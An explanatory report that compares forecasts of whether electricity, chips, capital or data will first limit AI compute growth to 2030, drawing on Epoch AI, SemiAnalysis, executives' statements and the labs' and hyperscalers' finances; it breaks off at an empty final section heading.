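# Why forecasters disagree about what will first limit AI scaling

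## What it means for one constraint to bind first

AI models run on specialized chips that companies install by the thousand in data centers. "Compute" means both the capacity of those chips and the calculations they carry out. Developers use compute to train models, run research experiments and answer users' requests, which is called inference. In 2024 the research group Epoch AI found that the compute used in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year, faster than mobile phones spread in the 1980s. It also found that this growth accounted for a large part of the improvement in models.

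Fourfold annual growth for ten years would multiply compute by about a million, so hardly anyone expects the pace to last. Forecasters disagree about whether electricity, chips, money or data will slow it first, though some of them are answering different questions.

### From money to compute

The money comes from customers and investors. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the frontier labs (developers of the most capable models), mostly rent their compute from cloud companies, while Google and Meta mostly own theirs, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). A lab that rents compute is buying reserved chip capacity, networking and storage, according to Axios' *How the currency of the AI economy actually works* (2026), and somebody else owns the building. Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the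 end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count.

A lab can get chips and data centers without having the purchase price in cash. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes one case, in which the funding depends more on revenue that lenders expect than on revenue already earned. In November 2025 Anthropic had less than $9 billion in annualized revenue and announced a $50 billion building program. It committed to lease more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU chips for five years. A company created for that deal borrows from investors, buys the equipment and repays the loans from Anthropic's lease payments. Other companies borrowed about $15 billion against future rent to put up the buildings. Broadcom and Google, which both profit when more TPUs go into service, promised to cover part of the losses if the payments stop.

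There are delays all along this chain. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) points out that labs often have to buy capacity before they know how many customers they will have. Their suppliers commit even earlier. The chip analyst Dylan Patel said in a March 2026 interview, *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, that a big part of Google's $180 billion in capital expenditure for the year was going to deposits for turbines due in 2028 and 2029, and another part to data centers for 2027. So a year's spending is a poor guide to the compute that arrives that year.

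A training run also needs data, and developers can buy only some of it. Epoch AI put the indexed web at about 500 trillion words in 2024 and projected that it would grow by half by 2030, far more slowly than training compute. Unlike a developer short of chips, one short of good data can still fill a data center and serve customers from it. But a larger training run would improve its model less, so it has less reason to pay for one.

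### A test for a binding constraint

A binding constraint is the input whose shortage sets how much compute gets built, so that more of any other input would not help. Leaving data aside, the simplest model is

new compute = min(M, C, P)

where M is the amount of compute that the available money could buy, C the amount that the available chips could supply, and P the amount that finished buildings with power could run. Suppose that in some year these come to 12, 10 and 8 gigawatts of servers. The industry builds 8. To find out which input binds, add one unit of it, hold everything else fixed, and see whether compute rises. A ninth gigawatt of powered buildings produces a ninth gigawatt of compute. An eleventh gigawatt of chips goes into a warehouse.

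Microsoft faced a similar situation in late 2025. Redmond Magazine's *Microsoft Is Sitting on a Pile of Unused GPUs* (2025) quotes Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, on the risk of having "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in", which he said was already his problem. More chips would not have helped. Nadella was complaining about finishing buildings close enough to power, which is a narrower problem than a national shortage of electricity. This was also only one company's experience. A few months later, Dylan Patel said that Google had data centers but could not get enough of its own TPUs made to fill them, so it had to install Nvidia's chips as well.

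Economists who study poor countries use the same idea. In *Diagnostics Before Prescription*, Dani Rodrik argues that some constraints bind more than others and that a government should look for the most serious one before it picks a remedy. Finding that constraint in AI is complicated because buyers plan ahead. A company that expects to be short of power will order fewer chips, so idle chips never pile up. Two inputs can also run out together. If powered buildings in the example rise to 10 gigawatts, they tie with chips, and an extra gigawatt of either one alone adds nothing.

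Prices give a little evidence about which constraint is binding. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the price of an hour on an AI chip had risen about 30% that year, and Dylan Patel had seen labs pay as much as $2.40 an hour for chips that cost about $1.40 an hour to provide. Margins that large would normally attract financing for more supply, so they suggest that money was not the binding constraint in early 2026, though they don't show which physical input was short.

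### Units and conversions

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with fractional parts. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model. Training OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, likely took around 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, according to Epoch AI. Chip speed is measured in FLOP per second. Nvidia's H100, the usual yardstick, has a peak speed of about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second on 8-bit numbers, the low-precision format that most frontier training now uses. Epoch AI's *Methodology* measures any collection of chips in H100-equivalents by dividing its total peak speed by the H100's.

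In practice, chips do less work than their peak speed allows. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,000 H100s for 72 days, using a 16-bit format that halves the chip's top speed. Even at that halved speed, the chips could have done about 10²⁶ operations, but the run used 4 × 10²⁵, or roughly 40% of that.

Power companies and builders count in gigawatts, but they don't all count the same thing. IT capacity is the power that servers and their network equipment draw at full load. Facility demand also includes cooling, lighting and losses in the electrical equipment. Epoch AI assumes that these add 20% at the peak for hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies) and 40% for other owners. Across the 96 sites in its public database, 15.1 gigawatts of IT capacity become 19.6 gigawatts of facility demand, an average increase of 30%. Single sites can differ noticeably from that average, and Epoch AI gives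 a range of 20 to 50%.

Generators need a further margin because they break down and need servicing. Elon Musk, whose company xAI built its own gas plant for a data center near Memphis, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *In 36 months, the cheapest place to put AI will be space* to allow 40% for cooling in the hottest hour of the year, then another 20 to 25% for generators out of service. A site on the public grid shares spare generators with other customers, but someone still has to build them.

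One gigawatt of IT capacity can run about 819,000 H100s. Each chip draws 700 watts. Epoch AI estimates that the rest of the server multiplies this by 1.53 and that switches and other IT equipment multiply it again by 1.14, which brings the total to about 1,221 watts per chip.

| Level | Multiplier | Watts per H100 | Gigawatts for 819,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip alone | | 700 | 0.57 |
| Server | 1.53 | 1,071 | 0.88 |
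| All IT equipment | 1.14 | 1,221 | 1.00 |
| Facility at peak | 1.3 | 1,587 | 1.30 |
| On-site generators | 1.2 to 1.25 | 1,905 to 1,984 | 1.56 to 1.63 |

The server and IT multipliers describe Nvidia's later GB200 systems, but with a 40% facility overhead they give 1,709 watts per H100, close to the 1,700 watts that Epoch AI reported in 2024. If those 819,000 chips trained one model for 100 days at 40% of their peak 8-bit speed, they would perform about 5.6 × 10²⁷ operations, about 280 times the training compute of GPT-4.

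Converting a forecast in gigawatts into a forecast of compute requires assuming a figure for computation per watt, which depends on the chip. SemiAnalysis, Dylan Patel's research firm, estimated that 200 megawatts of cooling at an xAI site was enough for about 110,000 GB200 chips, or 1.8 kilowatts each. Musk's figure is about 330,000 of the similar GB300 for each gigawatt of generators. Without his margins for cooling and servicing, that is between 1.7 and 1.8 kilowatts per chip, which agrees with SemiAnalysis's estimate. Each of these newer chips draws more power than an H100 but does far more computation. Based on Epoch AI's site data, OpenAI's data center in Abilene, Texas, has about 1.24 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt of IT capacity, while Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana, which runs on Amazon's own chips, has about 0.79 million.

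Capacity also differs from average use. These data centers typically draw 60 to 80% of their capacity over time. The gap is wider for US power generation as a whole. Epoch AI put generating capacity at around 1,200 gigawatts and average output in 2023 at 477 gigawatts, so a data center's share of average output is about two and a half times its share of capacity.

### Which compute, where and when

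The largest single training run and the world's total AI compute can hit their limits years apart. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, when chipmakers had sold about 20 million in all. A lab with a share that small can grow faster than the total by increasing its share. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic together hold 20% of the world's compute and quadruple it every year while the total triples. They double their share in two and a half years and hold about 80% after five, after which they can't grow much faster than the total. One run also uses only part of a lab's compute. Epoch AI guessed in 2024 that the best-supplied company might control a third of US AI power capacity and put 80% of that into a single run, or about a quarter of the US total.

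Chips are easier to move between countries than electricity, so the constraint that binds first can differ by country. *Elon Musk warns the U.S. could soon be producing more chips than it can turn on* (Rogelberg, 2026, in Fortune) reports Musk's view that China does not have this problem. Musk told Dwarkesh Patel that China would make vast numbers of chips if it could buy lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML, which export bans prevent. Power could therefore bind first in the United States and chips in China. A US power shortage would also reduce the world's compute by less than it reduced US compute, provided that some of the chips went to other countries. Epoch AI already lists a 473-megawatt AI data center in Malaysia.

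The forecast year matters because some inputs take much longer to expand than others. Amazon has built data centers in as little as eight months, Dylan Patel said, whereas a chip factory takes two to three years to build. Musk estimates that a factory takes five years from its start to reach full production with few defects. The supply of chips in 2027 therefore depends mostly on factories that already exist or are well under way. There is still time to build some more factories for 2030, and the input that takes longest to expand is the most likely to bind.

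A constraint can slow the growth of compute without putting a ceiling on it. If the world owned 20 million H100-equivalents and added 20 million every year, its stock would grow by 100% in the first year, 50% in the second and 33% in the third. Compute would keep rising even though spending was flat. Epoch AI makes the same point about a possible slowdown around 2029, and sees no reason to expect a "wall" in AI progress. Construction time can also slow growth. xAI finished its first Colossus cluster, with over 100,000 H100s, in 122 days, but Epoch AI estimates that Meta's much larger Hyperion will take four to five years. In Epoch AI's 2024 analysis, the closest thing to a true ceiling comes from training steps that must run in sequence, each taking some minimum time. With 2024 hardware, that ceiling would be at least 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP per training run, or 15 times the largest run that Epoch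 AI thought likely to be feasible by 2030.

### What makes a disagreement a crux

A crux is a question whose answer would change a forecaster's conclusion. Many disagreements are not cruxes. For example, two analysts can disagree about whether a GB300 needs 1.7 or 1.8 kilowatts, but the answer won't change either analyst's view of which limit comes first.

Musk and Dylan Patel name different limits because they are talking about different years. In early 2026 Musk told Dwarkesh Patel that the limiting factor was electricity, and that chips would start piling up unused towards the end of that year. Dylan Patel said the limit in 2028 or 2029 would be ASML's machines, the only ones that can print the finest patterns on advanced chips. Musk expects that within three years it will be cheapest to run AI in orbit on solar power, and that chips will be the limiting factor from then on. Both therefore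 expect chips to be the limit in 2029. Knowing ASML's output that year would not settle the difference between their answers, because Musk's claim about electricity is about 2026.

Elon Musk and Dylan Patel disagree even when both are talking about 2027. Musk says that gas turbines are sold out through 2030, while Patel thinks the United States can expand its power supply without much trouble. Both forecasts depend on whether data center owners can get generators quickly. If they can, Musk loses his main reason for expecting idle chips. Otherwise, Patel has to move power back to the top of his list of constraints for the next few years.

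## What the main forecasters predict

Much of the debate starts from a report that Epoch AI published in August 2024. Its researchers asked whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. On that trend, the largest training run in 2030 would use about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 10,000 times as much as GPT-4. They concluded that a run of that size would probably be feasible, and that power would be the first limit on larger runs, followed by chips. Epoch AI's researchers have since become less worried about power. Some policy analysts still expect power to be the first limit, while SemiAnalysis now expects chips to be.

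### Four ceilings on a training run

Epoch AI worked out separate limits for power, chips, data and latency (the unavoidable delays in steps that must run in sequence). It assumed that a training run would last two to nine months and that one company could gather only 10 to 40% of the available chips, or of the power spread across many data centers.

| Constraint | Supply in 2030 | Largest run, in FLOP |
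|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across linked data centers | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

A token is the unit of data that a model processes, such as a word or part of a word.

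Epoch AI based its power estimate on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, whose 16,000 chips needed 27 megawatts. A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would take 5,000 times as many operations. Epoch AI expected chips to do four times as much per watt by 2030, the use of 8-bit numbers to double that, and runs to last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times Llama's power, or roughly 6 gigawatts.

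Epoch AI estimated that power would be a tighter limit than chips. It assumed that US data center capacity would grow 15% a year, from 40 gigawatts to 90. Other computing would use 60 gigawatts, leaving 30 for AI. The best-supplied company could put about 8 gigawatts into one run, only a third more than the run would need. The central estimate for chips was 100 million H100-equivalents, enough for 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP, or more than four times the trend.

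This ranking was never very firm. The top of the power range is above the central estimate for chips, and the bottom of the data range is below the bottom of the chip range. The ranking also depended heavily on the 15% growth rate, which Epoch AI drew from utilities' plans and outside forecasts and called "arguably conservative".

Epoch AI's central estimate for US AI capacity was far too low. The world's AI data centers reached about 30 gigawatts in the last quarter of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. Patel estimates that more than 70% of AI data centers are in the United States and expected the country to add about 20 gigawatts in 2026. If both figures are roughly right, US AI capacity passed 30 gigawatts in 2026, four years earlier than Epoch AI had estimated.

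In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's researchers accepted Epoch AI's 2024 analysis but added that it offers no evidence that developers will be willing to spend the hundreds of billions of dollars required. Epoch AI had discussed that question only briefly, so "feasible" in its report means that the physical inputs could exist, not that developers will pay for them.

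### How Epoch AI's view changed

In September 2025 Epoch AI published an argument that compute scaling would slow because of increasing lead times, the waits between ordering something and being able to use it. Three months later Anson Ho, Yafah Edelman, Josh You and Jean-Stanislas Denain argued in an essay for Epoch AI, *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?*, that power is less of a bottleneck than people think.

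The 2024 report estimated that by 2030 the infrastructure to power the chips would cost about 40% as much as the chips themselves. It also estimated that a company could arrange a rapid expansion of gas or solar power within three to five years of deciding to. A company that can afford the chips can therefore probably get the power too, if it decides early enough.

By May 2026, Epoch AI was instead asking how long OpenAI and Anthropic can keep increasing their share of the world's AI compute. The five labs with the most compute probably used less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025, so OpenAI and Anthropic can still grow by outbidding other users.

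Once there is little left to take from others, fourfold annual growth would require the industry to more than double its capital expenditure every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Doubling alone would bring it to $8 trillion in 2030. That would be 7 or 8% of today's world economy, based on Epoch AI's figure of almost 1% of gross world product for $1 trillion. Epoch AI considers such growth feasible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically.

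So far, the two leading labs, Anthropic and OpenAI, are still expanding their compute faster than the industry as a whole. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts growth in compute spending at fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. Spending is an imperfect measure of compute because prices per chip-hour change, but these rates fit the May argument. Epoch AI also concluded in August that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit. It therefore currently expects the leading labs to have room to grow for a few years, after which the size of the whole industry becomes the limit.

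### SemiAnalysis's moving bottleneck

Dylan Patel and his colleagues at SemiAnalysis think the bottleneck keeps moving. In 2023 it was packaging, the step that joins processors and memory into one unit, and in 2025 it was power and data centers. By March 2026, according to *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), the industry was "firmly in the silicon shortage phase".

The order follows from how long each supplier needs to expand. Packaging plants and data centers are simpler than chip factories, so their owners caught up first. Chipmakers could also delay building new factories by shifting capacity from phones and PCs to AI. Patel thinks little of that capacity is left to shift, since Nvidia is already the largest customer of both TSMC, which makes most advanced AI chips, and SK Hynix, the largest memory maker.

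Chiam and colleagues estimate that AI would take just under 60% of the output of TSMC's 3-nanometer production lines in 2026 and 86% in 2027. They expect TSMC to fall short of demand for two years. TSMC needs more cleanroom, the dust-free factory space where its machines operate, before it can install more of them. If phone makers gave up some of their share of that output, AI chip designers would soon run short of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip. This memory uses about three times as much factory capacity per bit as ordinary memory.

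Patel expects ASML's EUV machines to become the limit by 2028 or 2029, because the company can raise its output only from about 70 a year to a little over 100 by 2030. Growth could still be very fast until then. Patel estimates that the machines in place in 2030 could make up to 200 gigawatts of AI chips a year if they made nothing else, compared with 20 or 30 gigawatts in 2026.

In *From Fab To Token*, a talk about SemiAnalysis's research, Jordan Nanos predicts that by the end of 2028 there will be more data center capacity than chips to fill it. Outsiders could check this forecast, but Nanos warns that the outcome isn't certain, and the chart showing the surplus has no scale, so its size is unknown.

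*US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas et al., 2026), published by SemiAnalysis in June 2026, predicts that by 2027 the US grid will have no reliable capacity to spare for large new customers. This is compatible with what Patel, a co-author, said in March, that power would not stop US scaling, because a data center can get power without the grid. Its owner can install gas turbines, engines or fuel cells on the site, an arrangement known as behind the meter. The article predicts that such sites will supply well over half of new US data center capacity from 2028.

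Grid supply is not a binding constraint for a developer that can get generators. Another gigawatt from the grid would save the developer money but wouldn't increase the amount of compute it builds. The saving would also be small. Patel calculates that doubling the price of power would add only about ten cents, or 7%, to the hourly cost of running an H100.

All of this depends on developers getting the generators, the air permits and the workers to install the generators. Patel calls labor "a humongous constraint" and expects builders to ease it by assembling more of each data center in Asian factories. If developers can't get all three, the same facts about the grid would support the view that power will limit scaling first.

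### The case for electricity

*The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, a 2025 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, calls electricity the "most acutely binding constraint" on US computing capacity. Its central idea is speed-to-power, a measure of how quickly a new data center can get electricity. But the paper assumes that electricity is a tighter constraint than chips, then surveys demand, locations and types of power plant. It provides much better evidence that power is slow to arrive than that chips are easier to get.

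CSIS's *The Rise of "Watt's Law"* also calls power the significant binding constraint. It proposes that AI capability grows with available power multiplied by improvements in hardware, software and operations. This rule doesn't include the number of chips, so it can't show that power is scarcer than chips.

Morgan Stanley's analysts estimated that US data centers would be 44 gigawatts short of power between 2025 and 2028, The Daily Star reported. In *Bridging the Gap*, Long and Lee (2025) of Goldman Sachs also called the grid's slow growth a critical bottleneck, but they estimated that the US grid has 76 to 126 gigawatts of spare capacity for customers that can pause their demand for a few hours when the grid is under strain. Even the low figure is 1.7 times Morgan Stanley's shortfall. For this capacity to cover the shortfall, utilities would have to agree to connect data centers on those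 terms, and the capacity would have to be where data centers need it.

Executives also disagree about what will limit scaling first. Satya Nadella and Elon Musk both complained that chips were arriving faster than powered buildings to put them in. But on an earnings call in early 2026, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said he had asked the cloud companies about power and they told him they had planned for it five or six years earlier. They said that "silicon from TSMC is a bottleneck", as quoted in Stratechery. Companies that want more chips have a reason to tell TSMC this, so it is weak evidence about the whole industry. It does show that some of the largest buyers were not asking TSMC to slow down while they looked for power.

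The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by a large group of experts, is more optimistic about both power and chips. It predicts that US power projects will support training runs on the scale of 10 gigawatts, so energy will probably not stop compute scaling before 2030. It describes chip production as a significant constraint, but one that is also unlikely to stop the largest models growing at current rates before 2030 "if investment is sustained". According to the report, a training run with 100,000 times GPT-4's compute, or about 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP, is possible by then. That is ten times Epoch AI's 2024 figure and at the top of Epoch's range for power.

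A year earlier, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) estimated that the largest training run in 2030 would need 1 to 5 gigawatts. The 10 gigawatts in the 2026 edition is how much the supply could support, not how much a run would use, so the change is smaller than it looks. The 2026 edition also cites an estimate that one company can hold 10 to 40% of the world's AI chips, the same range Epoch AI had assumed. When this report and Google DeepMind's both agree with Epoch AI, the three should not count as independent forecasts.

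### Skeptics

Some people in finance expect money to run out before chips or power. The Information calls capital the primary bottleneck. It cites Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's estimate that a gigawatt of data center capacity can cost as much as $50 billion, and McKinsey's projection that demand could reach 156 gigawatts by 2030. The total cost could approach $7 trillion.

That sum is less daunting when spread over several years. Hyperscaler capital expenditure is trending toward $770 billion in 2026 and over $1 trillion in 2027, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). If it then grew by about 30% a year, compared with about 70% recently, the total would reach $7 trillion by the end of 2030. But not all of this money goes to AI, and capital expenditure already takes up most of the hyperscalers' operating profits, so much of the increase would have to come from new revenue or from lenders.

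It is unclear whether lenders can supply that much. Epsilon Theory (2025) cites a J.P. Morgan breakdown that left $1.4 trillion of data center funding to alternative sources of capital and governments. Investors have lent nearly $50 billion for Anthropic's building program, about 3.5% of that amount. Such loans are therefore possible, but the market for them would have to become many times larger.

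The investor Michael Burry thinks companies overestimate how long their chips will last. According to Patel, Burry gives a chip three years or less, while a common assumption is five. If Burry is right, owners have less time to earn back the price of each chip, and the profits they report now are too high. Patel agrees that the price of an H100 would fall from $2 an hour in 2024 to $1 in 2026 and $0.70 in 2027 if customers could buy unlimited numbers of newer chips. But newer chips are in short supply, and better software lets the same H100 do more valuable work, so its price has risen. Burry's argument therefore gets stronger if the shortage ends, and a forecaster who expects it to last until 2030 has less reason to worry that old chips will lose their value.

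The energy analyst Amory Lovins doubts that AI will need so much electricity. Lovins (2025) warns of wasting hundreds of billions of dollars on unneeded data centers and power supplies, and recalls that the coal industry claimed in 1999 that information technology would need half of US electricity by 2020. Patel puts data centers' current share at only 3 or 4%. Lovins also points out that the technical efficiency of AI quadruples roughly every year.

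Efficiency gains reduce electricity use only if demand grows more slowly than efficiency. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year, but calls its estimates highly uncertain. If demand grew tenfold and efficiency fourfold, electricity use would still grow 2.5-fold. OpenAI's data center capacity tripled in both 2024 and 2025. Lovins's warning applies more to a utility building plants that will last for decades than to a lab looking for power next year. If demand collapsed, a lack of customers would limit AI companies before a lack of electricity did.

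Larger training runs might also not be worthwhile. The *International AI Safety Report* said in 2025 that the returns from traditional scaling might diminish significantly, and it cited OpenAI's o1, a model that spends extra computation on a problem before it answers, as a possible alternative. In that case labs would still want a lot of compute, but they would use more of it for inference and have less reason to pay for a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

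Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* predicts that more compute, more data and better algorithms will keep producing meaningful gains. It estimates that algorithmic progress doubles effective compute every eight months, which is about a 2.8-fold increase each year.

It is hard to tell from recent models who is right. Patel says that GPT-5.4 is far better than GPT-4, even though it uses a smaller part of its network for each token and is cheaper to run. Skeptics could take this as a sign that better methods matter more than size, but a smaller model can still need more training compute, because its developers may train it for longer or on more data. By Epoch AI's figures, Anthropic's annualized revenue grew about fivefold in the first months of 2026 and had passed $47 billion by May. This growth shows that customers value the newer models, but it can't be used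 to work out how much of the improvement came from compute.

### Which disagreements remain

The table lists what each forecaster is actually predicting. "Crux" is the question whose answer would do most to change the forecast.

| Forecaster | Quantity | Horizon | First constraint | Crux |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, August 2024 | Largest training run | 2030 | Power, then chips | How fast can US data center power grow? |
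| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Compute of the leading labs | Next few years | World supply of compute, and the money to expand it | Can AI spending more than double every year? |
| Chiam and colleagues | AI chip production | 2026 to 2027 | TSMC's 3-nanometer capacity, then memory | How soon can chipmakers add factory space? |
| Patel | World AI chip production | 2028 to 2030 | EUV tools | How many can ASML make? |
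| Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues | New US data centers | 2026 to 2030 | The grid, but on-site power fills the gap | Can owners get enough generators? |
| Musk | Chips that owners can switch on | Late 2026 to about 2029 | Electricity | Can owners get enough turbines? |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Largest training run | Until 2030 | None that stops scaling | Will investment continue? |
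| CSIS | US computing capacity | No fixed date | Electricity | How quickly can a new site get power? |
| The Information | Data center construction | 2030 | Capital | Will lenders fund trillions of dollars? |
| Lovins | Electricity use by AI | Open | Demand | Will use grow faster than efficiency? |

Several of these forecasts don't conflict, because they are about different things. CSIS can be right that slow grid connections hold back US computing as a whole, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* is right that one company could still find 10 gigawatts for its largest run. Nadella could have unused chips in the same winter that TSMC's factories were sold out, because different companies were short of different things. Epoch AI can be confident about near-term financing and still warn about the early 2030s, when the sums would be several times larger.

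In the dispute about generators, the evidence so far favors Patel over Musk, though most of the new on-site power in SemiAnalysis's forecast has yet to be built. Musk expected idle chips to start piling up towards the end of 2026. In November Epoch AI still described demand for AI chips as outstripping supply, which would be unlikely if a large stock of them sat idle. In June Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues had also found that developers got around the turbine shortage far more easily than many had feared.

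Nanos expects data centers to stand empty for lack of chips at the end of 2028, while Morgan Stanley's analysts expect US data centers to be tens of gigawatts short of power over the years before that. Nanos counts data centers worldwide, so sites outside the United States could explain part of the disagreement. But a large surplus of powered buildings in the United States would mean that Morgan Stanley had underestimated how much power developers could get without the grid.

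## AI revenue and the money for new compute

Revenue limits scaling indirectly, because labs and cloud companies order compute long before they know how many customers will use it. The pace of scaling depends on how much revenue these companies and their lenders expect. Quarterly results matter mainly because they change those expectations.

### Ordering compute before the customers arrive

Suppose a lab earns $100 billion a year and expects to earn $300 billion next year. It orders compute that will cost $180 billion, or 60% of the expected revenue. If revenue only doubles, compute takes 90% of it. If revenue grows by half, to $150 billion, compute costs more than the lab earns, and the lab has to borrow, sell shares or break its contracts. Ordering too little is a milder problem, since the lab then turns customers away or buys compute at short notice.

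Anthropic made the milder mistake of underestimating demand. The newsletter writer taekim, in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warning about "players who are YOLO-ing", or gambling recklessly, and argues that Anthropic will probably suffer for its underestimate. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent xAI's entire Colossus 1 data center and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year, possibly at a large premium, according to Epoch AI. That is more than Anthropic spent on compute in 2025.

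Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million in one quarter. In a securities filing, Anthropic attributed the change mainly to its short-term compute, which it said costs significantly more than compute under multi-year deals. It is now replacing that compute with long-term contracts, which cost less per hour but are much harder to get out of.

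### What the two leading labs earn and owe

| Third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17.0 billion | $10 billion |
| Revenue in the previous quarter | $11.6 billion | $6.7 billion |
| Adjusted operating margin | 15% | −109% |
| Yearly growth in compute spending | 4× | 3× |
| Spending commitments | $895 billion | $750 billion |

The OpenAI results come from reports of what it told investors, which Dina (2026) collects in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. Anthropic's revenue lead is smaller than it looks because, when a customer buys through a cloud company, Anthropic counts the full sale and OpenAI counts only its own share. The two companies' commitments are not quite comparable. Anthropic's figure covers all its purchases and leases, most of them for compute, while OpenAI's is a September tally of compute deals alone, from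 Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

A margin of −109% means that OpenAI spent more than two dollars for every dollar of revenue. Anthropic's revenue roughly covers its costs. Its operating loss included $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations, without which it would have made a profit of about $1.4 billion. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the quarter, a little under 60% of its revenue.

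Anthropic has $895.4 billion in commitments, 13 times its revenue at the third quarter's annual rate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that this total excludes another $150 to $175 billion in estimated compute payments. If Anthropic paid the $895 billion evenly over ten years, it would owe about $90 billion a year, compared with current annualized revenue of $68 billion. Its $147 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit would cover those payments for about 20 months. Anthropic can meet these commitments if its revenue doubles once or twice more, but probably not if growth stops soon.

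The two labs' combined revenue has kept growing so far. It rose 47% in one quarter, from $18.3 billion to $27 billion, and four quarters of growth at that rate would multiply it by 4.7. In *An update on AI's most important number*, Josh You and Lynette Bye (2026) put the labs' combined revenue, measured as an annual rate, at $2.1 billion at the start of 2024, $6.5 billion a year later, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August.

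You and Bye see two possible explanations for this growth. Coding agents may have become good enough to be worth paying for around the end of 2025, producing a burst of sales that will fade. Something similar happened after ChatGPT came out, when OpenAI's revenue grew more than tenfold in 2023 and then only threefold in 2024. Alternatively, each improvement in the models may open a new market, with office work outside programming the obvious next one. Growth would then continue as long as models keep getting better at things customers pay for.

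The labs are also getting less money for each unit of work. Lower prices and contract discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million, and Dina attributes part of OpenAI's recovery to aggressive price cuts. Cheaper tokens can increase use enough to raise revenue, as they seem to have done in 2026, but they can also make a lab's need for compute grow faster than the income that pays for it.

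### How much the cloud companies can spend

Most of the money for new data centers still comes from the hyperscalers. According to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), capital expenditure by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta was over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. They expect to spend $720 to $740 billion in the full year. They have not given investors figures for 2027, but Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Google's parent, Alphabet, expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably reach $1 trillion in 2027.

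A trillion dollars would mean slower growth, since it is 37% more than the 2026 figure and hyperscaler capital expenditure has recently grown about 70% a year. AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so 37% more money would buy about 1.8 times as much new compute, compared with the recent trend of about 2.5 times. Other buyers could make up some of the difference, and the hyperscalers could spend more of their budgets on AI.

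Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a typical one-gigawatt AI data center at $38 billion. At that price, $1 trillion would pay for about 26 gigawatts if all of it went to AI. Patel estimated that 20 to 30 gigawatts of chips would be produced in 2026 alone. The hyperscalers therefore don't have much more money than they would need to put those chips to use, and the labs' own deals with lenders matter more than they did when cloud companies paid for nearly everything.

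The four hyperscalers have little spare cash left to increase their spending faster. Their combined free cash flow, the cash left from operations after capital expenditure, fell from $209 billion to $62 billion in a year, and in the third quarter it was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta. Raising capital expenditure to $1 trillion would take about $270 billion more than in 2026, over four times that $62 billion. The rest would have to come from profit growth or borrowing.

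Some of the borrowing happens outside the hyperscalers' accounts. Meta owns 20% of two data center projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion in total. Its partners put up the other $33 billion or so, and Meta will start paying rent when the sites open in 2028 and 2029.

The interest rates on the loans for Anthropic's Google chips show unusually clearly how confident lenders are. Epoch AI describes three layers of debt. Broadcom has promised to cover losses on two of them, worth $30 billion, up to a reported $29 billion. The larger of these two layers, $24 billion, pays 5.75% interest. The third layer, $4.5 billion, has no such promise, but lenders were willing to rely on Anthropic and the resale value of its chips in return for 8.5% a year. They also get their money back last, so the gap of 2.75 percentage points overstates the value of Broadcom's promise.

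Broadcom and its financial partners call this the first deal on a platform for more than 20 gigawatts through 2028. At the first deal's price, 20 gigawatts would require close to $700 billion of debt. The deal supports Epoch AI's view that financing won't limit scaling soon. It is less clear whether investors would lend twenty times as much on similar terms, because the lenders in the first deal didn't yet hold many loans that all depend on the same few labs.

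### How long the labs can outgrow the industry

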